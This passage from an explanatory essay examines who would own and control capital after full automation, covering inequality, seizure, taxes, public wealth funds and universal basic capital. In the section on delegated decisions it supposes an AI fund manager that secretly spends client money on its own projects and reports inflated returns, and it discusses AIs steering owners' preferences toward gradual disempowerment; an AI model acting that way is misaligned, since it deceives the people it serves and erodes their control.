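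The calculation also assumes that people's spending keeps pace with their wealth, which is doubtful if they come to have all they want. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and people spend 3% of their wealth in the first year, then increase their spending by only 5% a year. A fifth of their wealth would then pay for all their future consumption, and the other four-fifths could grow as fast as the AIs' capital. The human share would never fall below about 88%. People who limited their spending in this way could therefore keep most of the economy indefinitely, provided their investments earned the same return as everyone else's.

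Owners of slow-growing assets would hold a shrinking share of total wealth. If landowners have half of all wealth and it grows by 3% a year while other capital grows by 20%, they hold about 18% after ten years and less than 5% after twenty. Their share could recover if the machine economy ran short of land. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) puts natural resources at no more than about 5% of world income today. It predicts that this share will reach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though this may take a long time. Anyone who had sold their land before then to pay the bills would miss the recovery.

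### Which people would own the machines?

Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with inequality between people. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital was useful only with workers to operate it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once machines can replace the workers, accumulating capital will no longer have this effect, and nothing will correct the inequality.

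Inequality would start from a high level. The Gini scale measures it from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States, the Gini score is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest recorded figure for any country of 0.63.

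Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a similar argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and inequality will stay the same. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow, because some people save more than others and only large investors can invest in many of the fastest-growing firms. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

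In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep accumulating forever. Investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough. If a machine loses 30% of its value to obsolescence every year and savers want a 3% return, a machine that costs 100 has to bring in 33 a year. If returns fall below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

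Obsolescence may be a weaker obstacle to accumulation than Albrecht suggests, because machines lose value largely when better or cheaper ones arrive. If the price of an equally good machine falls to 70 next year and 49 the year after, the machine has to earn only 23 in the first of those years and 16 in the second to be worth buying. A machine that earned 30 would be a bad investment this year and a good one next year. Accumulation would stop only if the value of what machines produced fell as fast as their cost, which depends on how soon buyers have had enough. Still, it matters for bargaining power whether capital's share of national income is 80% or 100%, because at 80% workers would still be doing something that others needed.

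Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds the assumptions absurd. They assume that people keep the capital, that property rights survive, and that people can still invest sensibly when AIs are far cleverer than they are. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Inequality itself doesn't trouble Mowshowitz. He thinks someone with a long and comfortable life need not mind that another person owns a galaxy, unless the owner can use that wealth to rule them.

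### The price of taking it by force

The earlier bargaining example also works with a landowner in place of the worker. With the same numbers, the landowner and the firm produce 100 together, the firm could make 20 alone, and an equal split of the surplus gives the landowner 45. But if the firm could seize the land, or persuade a government to seize it, at a cost of 30, it would keep 70 and the landowner would get nothing. The firm would therefore never agree to pay the landowner more than 30.

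| Cost of seizing the land | What the firm keeps if it seizes | Owner's income if they split the surplus | Owner's income if outside options are floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worth it | – | 45 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 95 | 2.5 | 5 |

An owner can demand no more than it would cost the other side to seize the asset, and that limit doesn't rise with the asset's value. If land helped to produce 1,000 but cost 30 to seize, its owner could get at most 30. The Osage were in this position when oil made their headrights very valuable and the local courts gave them little protection.

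In rich democracies, it is usually hard for a government to take an owner's land without paying, because doing so frightens other investors and requires officials and police who are willing to carry out the order. Broad automation could reduce both obstacles, because machines could do the evicting and a state with its own robot factories would need private investors less.

Land is a good target for seizure because a field yields as much grain, and a mine as much ore, for whoever takes it. Chips and robots need software and maintenance, but other machines could supply both. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider giving citizens equipment with "kill switches" that would let them shut it down or destroy it. This would make the equipment much less attractive to seize, though Trammell and Ho recognise that the switches could be very dangerous.

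Willing effort is harder to take by force. Suppose a worker produces 100 willingly but only 50 under guard, the guards cost 40, and the firm could make 20 without any worker. Forcing the worker would bring in only 10, so a threat to do so would not be credible.

American slaveholders held nearly four million people in 1860, and many grew rich from their work. On cotton plantations, an overseer could weigh what each person had picked and whip anyone who fell short. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that pain can extract hard physical effort but works badly for tasks that need care. That may be why Roman owners often let skilled slaves keep some earnings and buy their freedom. Stalin's government held aircraft designers such as Andrei Tupolev in prison workshops, but fed them better than ordinary camp prisoners and released some when their designs succeeded.

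Labour has therefore protected people only partly, and least when their work was easy to measure. But even slaveholders lost money when an enslaved person died, whereas someone who has seized a field loses nothing when its former owner dies.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep power by being able to destroy things, even if nobody needed them to produce anything. For example, if someone seizing an owner's assets would otherwise lose 30, an owner who could do 60 of damage in revenge would raise that loss to 90. Kulveit objected in a comment on their essay that weapons such as engineered viruses mostly endanger people and would do little damage to a state that ran on machines. A state that took the threat seriously would also have a reason to keep its population small and closely guarded. Kulveit's objection seems right about viruses, and it makes widespread destructive power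 a poor foundation for democracy.

### Who decides on the owner's behalf?

People could keep all their property and still have little say in how it is used. Suppose a better decision about a merger would raise a company's value by 1%. Someone with $10,000 in that company would gain $100, which might justify an afternoon of reading about the merger. If they had spread the $10,000 evenly across 1,000 companies, they would gain $0.10. Investing in the whole economy is the safest way to keep up with its growth, but it leaves owners with almost no reason to pay attention to any one company.

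Shareholders already leave many of these decisions to fund managers. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over far more of these decisions, because firms that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly and less well than their rivals.

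Davidson doesn't mind this if the AIs do what their owners want. Arbel and colleagues, who proposed companies that people own and AIs run, point out that owners are unlikely to let an AI spend the company's money on its own whims. But owners can't stop spending they don't notice. Suppose an AI manager earns 12% a year, spends 2 points of that on its own projects and reports 10%. If rival funds report 9%, its clients have good reason to be pleased. A law that stopped AIs from owning property wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would control the money without owning it. Davidson's claim that all income would go to people therefore depends on AIs being honest as well as on what the law allows.

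AIs could also influence what owners want. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents. The child has preferences, but the parents can usually change them, often just by explaining the consequences or suggesting something new. Davidson replies that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Such copying could protect people from addictive entertainment, but it would be less effective against a gradual loss of control, because an owner who approved everything an AI suggested might still be rich, healthy and happy.

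People can keep a title after losing the control that came with it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides what it collects. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If AIs pushed human owners aside as openly, the owners would at least know it was happening.

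### Small owners, large owners and time

Owners can lose their assets without seizure or deception, and small owners are the most likely to. Suppose two households each spend 110 a year and earn 10% on their savings. One starts with 1,000 and the other with 1,200. The first earns 100 in the first year, sells shares each year to cover the shortfall, and has almost nothing left after 25 years. The second earns 120 in the first year, reinvests what it doesn't spend, and has nearly 2,200 by then. Today the first household could make up the difference with a little extra work. Trammell and Patel warn that after full automation, a family that spent its capital would find it essentially impossible to recover.

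Redistribution could prevent this, but large owners would have strong reasons to oppose it. Suppose wealth averages 100 per person, but a typical person owns only 5. A 10% wealth tax, shared equally, would cost the typical person 0.50 and give everyone 10. Someone who owned a million would pay 100,000, and might well spend half of that on lobbying to stop the tax. Some small owners could also oppose it, fearing that a government that taxed fortunes would go on to tax homes.

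Ownership could also make people less cautious about automation. A worker with 20,000 in AI shares gains 10,000 if looser rules on automation raise the share price by half. They would see that gain at once, while the damage to their bargaining power at work may take years to appear.

On the other hand, people with some capital have savings to draw on in a dispute and a common interest in courts that can stand up to powerful firms. Trammell and Ho add that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including disabled and elderly people. But elderly people vote in large numbers, and today's workers expect to grow old. The owners of a fully automated economy might never expect to need the payments they fund.

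People may also fight back long before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual disempowerment paper for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to organise against changes they fear, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social conflict. Davidson argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to turn growing wealth into political and cultural influence, which would make resistance harder the longer people waited.

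If they are right, the best time to act would be when there was least sign of trouble. In the example where the human share of wealth falls from 90% to half in 73 years, it is still 80% after 27 years. People would have ample means to defend their position at that point, but they would also be richer than ever, so they might not see the need.

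## Which rules of ownership would keep bargaining power widely spread?

To protect their bargaining position, people could change the rules of ownership while they still have the means. Suppose the government pays two people 1,000 a month each, one as a benefit and the other as rent for a building. If it stops paying, the first can only protest and vote, while the second can rent the building to someone else. Similarly, some proposals for sharing the wealth from AI would give people something they could withhold, while others would give them only a payment that someone else could stop.

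Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives people. Charity from capital owners ranks lowest, followed by basic income, public wealth funds and personal shares. Machines with kill switches rank highest, because people could switch them off much as strikers withdraw their labour.

| Arrangement | How the income could stop | What people could refuse to give |
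|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Legislators cut the payment | Nothing except their votes in elections |
| Public wealth fund | Legislators or fund managers cut the payout | The fund's votes and money, if citizens control the managers |
| Personal shares that people can sell | The state seizes or taxes the shares, or the owner sells them | Shareholder votes, until they sell |
| Personal shares that people can't sell | The state seizes or taxes the shares | Shareholder votes, for life |
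| Machines with kill switches | Someone seizes the machines or disables the switches | The machines' output |

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

### What each tax could raise

Trammell told Patel that what a government taxes is a separate question from what it hands out. For example, a government can use a sales tax to fund grants of shares, or a land tax to fund cash payments.

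In March 2026 an American organisation began paying about $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost jobs to AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026). Paying that much to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or an eighth of GDP. The table gives rough figures for today's economy, on top of existing taxes and assuming that nobody changes their behaviour:

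| Source of money | What it would take to raise $4.1 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Land and natural resources | Impossible: a 100% tax would raise less than $1.6 trillion |
| Consumption | An 18% tax on all consumer spending |
| Capital income | A 27% tax, before allowing for depreciation |
| AI use | A 10% tax on $41 trillion of sales, more than the whole of GDP |
| A public fund paying out 5% a year | A fund of $82 trillion |

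The land figure supports Imas's objection that a land tax would bring in too little. It rests on Trammell and Patel's figure for natural resources' share of income, which is less than 5%. A high tax would also destroy much of homeowners' current wealth, because a 90% tax on a plot's rent would cut the plot's price by 90%. Exempting ordinary homes would protect their owners but reduce the revenue further. Still, land is easy to tax, and if it became the main bottleneck in a much larger machine economy, the same tax would raise far more.

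A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, so Growiec and colleagues think it could work well while the labour share is falling. The tax would take a larger share of poorer people's income, because they spend more of it, but an equal payment to everyone would more than make up for that. In the example, anyone who spent less than about $66,000 a year would gain. The tax would fail if machines came to use most output for purposes other than human consumption, because it wouldn't apply to those uses.

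By contrast, the capital tax rate needed in the example would fall from 27% to 14% if capital's share of income rose to 90%. But owners can move capital to countries that tax it less, so high rates would probably require international agreement.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies charge for. With a 10% tax, a company that sold $1 worth of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Countries without AI companies could therefore collect it too. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it, they would apply an average for that type of model, and would inspect the model itself only as a last resort.

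Irwin and colleagues don't estimate how much a token tax would raise, and they acknowledge that companies could avoid it by running free models on their own computers. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services. More fundamentally, Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, while nearly all income goes to chips and robots. Revenue from a token tax might then dwindle after a few years, just as people came to depend on it.

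Under a plan by Larsen and colleagues, governments would cap the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay citizens the proceeds. Citizens would still depend on a payment, but their government would control the permits that machine owners needed and could refuse to sell more.

### A government payment or a share in a company

Imas worries that if people depend on a cheque for their basic needs, "it really matters who's in power." In the interview with Patel, Imas called this a dangerous way to share power and contrasted it with universal basic capital, in which everyone owns shares with the same property rights as any other shareholder.

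Suppose a country's machines earn 1,000 a year for a single owner, and ten people live there. A 50% tax, divided equally, would pay each person 50. Giving them half of the shares, also divided equally, would pay the same. A new government that wanted to halve their income could cut the tax rate to 25% in an ordinary budget, but taking half of their shares would mean seizing property.

Payments can also shrink relative to capital income without anyone voting to cut them. Growiec and colleagues note that capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than their profits. If payments started at half of capital income and grew by 3% a year while capital income grew by 10%, they would equal about 13% of capital income after 20 years. Income from shares keeps up automatically, as long as the shares cover the parts of the economy that grow.

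But shares also depend on law. Kulveit's point that a property right is often just a row in a database applies to a citizen's share as much as to a billionaire's. A government could also leave the shares alone and tax the dividends at 90%. Imas's argument is strongest if ordinary people own the same kind of shares as the rich, because the tax would then fall on the rich too, and they would have their own reasons to resist it. A government could more easily single out a special class of "citizen shares" for such a tax.

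Owning shares doesn't guarantee control. Suppose the public owns 50% of a company, outside investors own 40% and the founders own 10%, but the founders' shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founders have 100 of the 190 votes and can outvote everyone else combined. Trammell and Ho mention arrangements that could prevent this, such as giving small shareholders a veto over certain changes. Without votes or a veto, shareholders have a claim on the profits but little power to block decisions.

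Personal shares also take time to pay out. Imas told Patel that they would do little for someone who lost a job in the next six months, while a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could start the day it became law. Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. Imas thinks a later government could abolish this tax, just as it could abolish a basic income. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, therefore assess eleven policies for their effects on people's agency and democratic power as well as on welfare.

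### What governments and AI companies have offered

The largest American proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). His bill would put the shares in a public fund that paid out 5% of its value each year, 凤凰网 reports. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the fund at $7 trillion. It would pay about $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per American, about what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. Owning half of the AI industry at its present value would usefully supplement wages but come nowhere near replacing them.

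President Trump has supported government stakes in technology companies. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026)). It also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

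Anthropic went a little further in October, when it said it would put 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund if shareholders approved. But 凤凰网 reports that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Judged by what it would allow people to refuse, the plan is closer to charity than to public ownership, because the public would hold neither the shares nor the votes.

Cash schemes are further along. The Marshall Islands, which has tens of thousands of people, introduced a nationwide basic income in 2025, according to 凤凰网. However, Growiec and colleagues write that no country has yet made one permanent.

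Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly to insure themselves against regulation. A government that owned half of a company would bear half of what a safety rule cost shareholders, which would give it a financial reason to avoid such rules. A fund independent of the regulators would reduce this conflict of interest, but elected politicians would still want its dividends.

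### Which shares should people get?

Patel raised the possibility that Anthropic could "go to zero" while an obscure robotics company took over the economy. Imas agreed that choosing the assets is the main risk of universal basic capital. Suppose there are ten companies worth 100 each, and in ten years one will be worth 5,000 and the rest nothing. People given shares in one company chosen at random would have a nine in ten chance of ending up with nothing, while people given the same value of shares spread equally across all ten would end up with five times what they started with.

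Trammell would therefore raise the money through a broad tax and use it to buy shares, instead of taking them from whichever companies are famous. Imas added that which shares to buy depends on who profits from AI. Electricity mostly benefited the businesses and households that used it, so if AI is similar, a fund that holds the whole stock market will do well. With social media, the platforms kept much of the gain. If AI follows that pattern, people will need shares in the few leading companies, some of which don't sell shares to the public. Trammell thinks this is manageable because the leading AI companies will probably go public.

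A fund also has to keep acquiring shares in new companies. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman that would make large firms give part of their shares to a public fund, possibly in proportion to their sales in the country so that they couldn't avoid the requirement by moving. Countries with no leading AI company could buy shares abroad, as Trammell recommends, but their claims would depend on foreign courts.

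### Why some rights can't be sold

Suppose 100 households each own a share that pays 10 a year and sells for 200. Every year, 5% of the households that still own a share have an emergency and sell it to rich investors, who keep every share they buy. The investors own half of the shares after 14 years and 90% after 45. Every seller got a fair price, but without wages few of them could ever buy a share back.

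Something similar happened much faster in Russia. In 1992 the government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and investors built up large holdings. By contrast, a 1971 American law gave Alaska Natives shares in regional and village corporations but banned their sale for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it.

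Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their holdings. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans, because someone who borrowed 200 and promised the lender every future dividend would effectively have sold the share. Trammell and Ho note that Americans already can't borrow against their future Social Security pensions.

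Owners give up a lot in return. They can't use the 200 to pay for an operation or start a business, and they can't get out if the company is failing. Until 1992, members of Mexico's communal farms couldn't legally sell or mortgage their land and could lose it if they left it unused, so they risked losing it if they moved away for a better job.

In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed a compromise in which citizens would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares in investment funds but not for money. Their holdings would return to the state when they died. People could leave a failing fund, but the rich couldn't buy up their shares, and each new generation would get its own coupons. Citizens couldn't turn their holdings into cash in an emergency, so they would also need insurance or public services.

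### Markets, equal points and divided land

Governments could also share out the use of a scarce good directly. Song compares a market with a system that gives everyone points they can spend only on that good and can't transfer. Suppose two people share 100 days a year at a beach, and one of them wants beach days three times as strongly as the other. In a market, the keener person spends 60% of their money on beach days and the other spends a third:

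| How they divide the days | Keener person | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Division that gives the most total wellbeing | 75 | 25 |
| Equal points | 50 | 50 |
| Market, each with 50 to spend | 64 | 36 |
| Market, keener person has 10 and the other has 90 | 17 | 83 |

The market allocates beach days better than equal points do when the two people are equally rich, because it accounts for how much each wants the beach, but it does much worse when the keener person is poor. Equal points therefore look more attractive as wealth becomes more unequal, though they prevent a poor person who doesn't care for beaches from selling the days to pay for something else. They also leave people dependent on whoever issues the points.

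In Song's model, dividing the ownership of land equally can make its use less equal. Suppose one household owns 70% of the land and has 30% of the other purchasing power, and a second household has the reverse. If the two kinds of wealth count equally, each household uses half of the land. If a reform then splits ownership of the land equally, the first household's use falls to 40% and the second's rises to 60%.

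Song simulated the same reform with 200 people. The reform raised the Gini score for access to land from 0 to 0.117 when landowners were poor in everything else, and lowered it from 0.235 to 0.117 when they were also the richest in other ways. The second case is probably more common among large landowners, but a reform that also took land from elderly farmers with little cash could hurt people it was meant to help.

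### Acting early or waiting

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The case for acting early also applies to any other rule that takes something from the owners of machines, because workers can still strike and governments still need the taxes workers pay. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of giving people control over machines, but warn that the number of politically feasible options may start to shrink.

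The case for waiting is that nobody knows which rules will be needed. Imas told Patel that economists disagree widely about the future of work, and Anthropic says it doesn't know which policies will work best. A government that acted now could hand out the wrong shares or discourage useful investment, and those mistakes would be harder to fix if later governments couldn't easily undo the rules.

Whether to introduce the rules now or later depends on how much leverage people would lose by waiting. Suppose good rules would be worth 100 to them if broad automation arrived, and introducing the rules now would cost 10 whether it arrived or not. Suppose also that the rules would be certain to pass now, but would have only a 40% chance of passing if people waited until broad automation was clearly happening. Acting now raises the chance by 60 percentage points, so it is worth the cost if the probability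 of broad automation is above one in six. (This ignores the cost of introducing the rules later, which would strengthen the case for acting now.) If the rules would still have a 90% chance later, acting now would make sense only if broad automation were certain.

A law can also pass now and take effect later. Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in the token tax once AI profits reach "transformative levels". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to unemployment. At around 5% unemployment, it would give more people government-backed investment accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would consider basic income or public wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

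However, unemployment could be a poor warning sign, because workers could lose most of their bargaining power while nearly all still had jobs. Imas thinks a slow decline into worse-paid work, like that of the telephone operators, may be among the worst outcomes because it never becomes an emergency. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income.

Legislators could also repeal a delayed law just before it took effect, when workers had less power to stop them. Shares people already owned would be harder to take back. A government could therefore give everyone a small voting stake in a broad fund now and decide later how much to add, though this would give people little income or influence at first.
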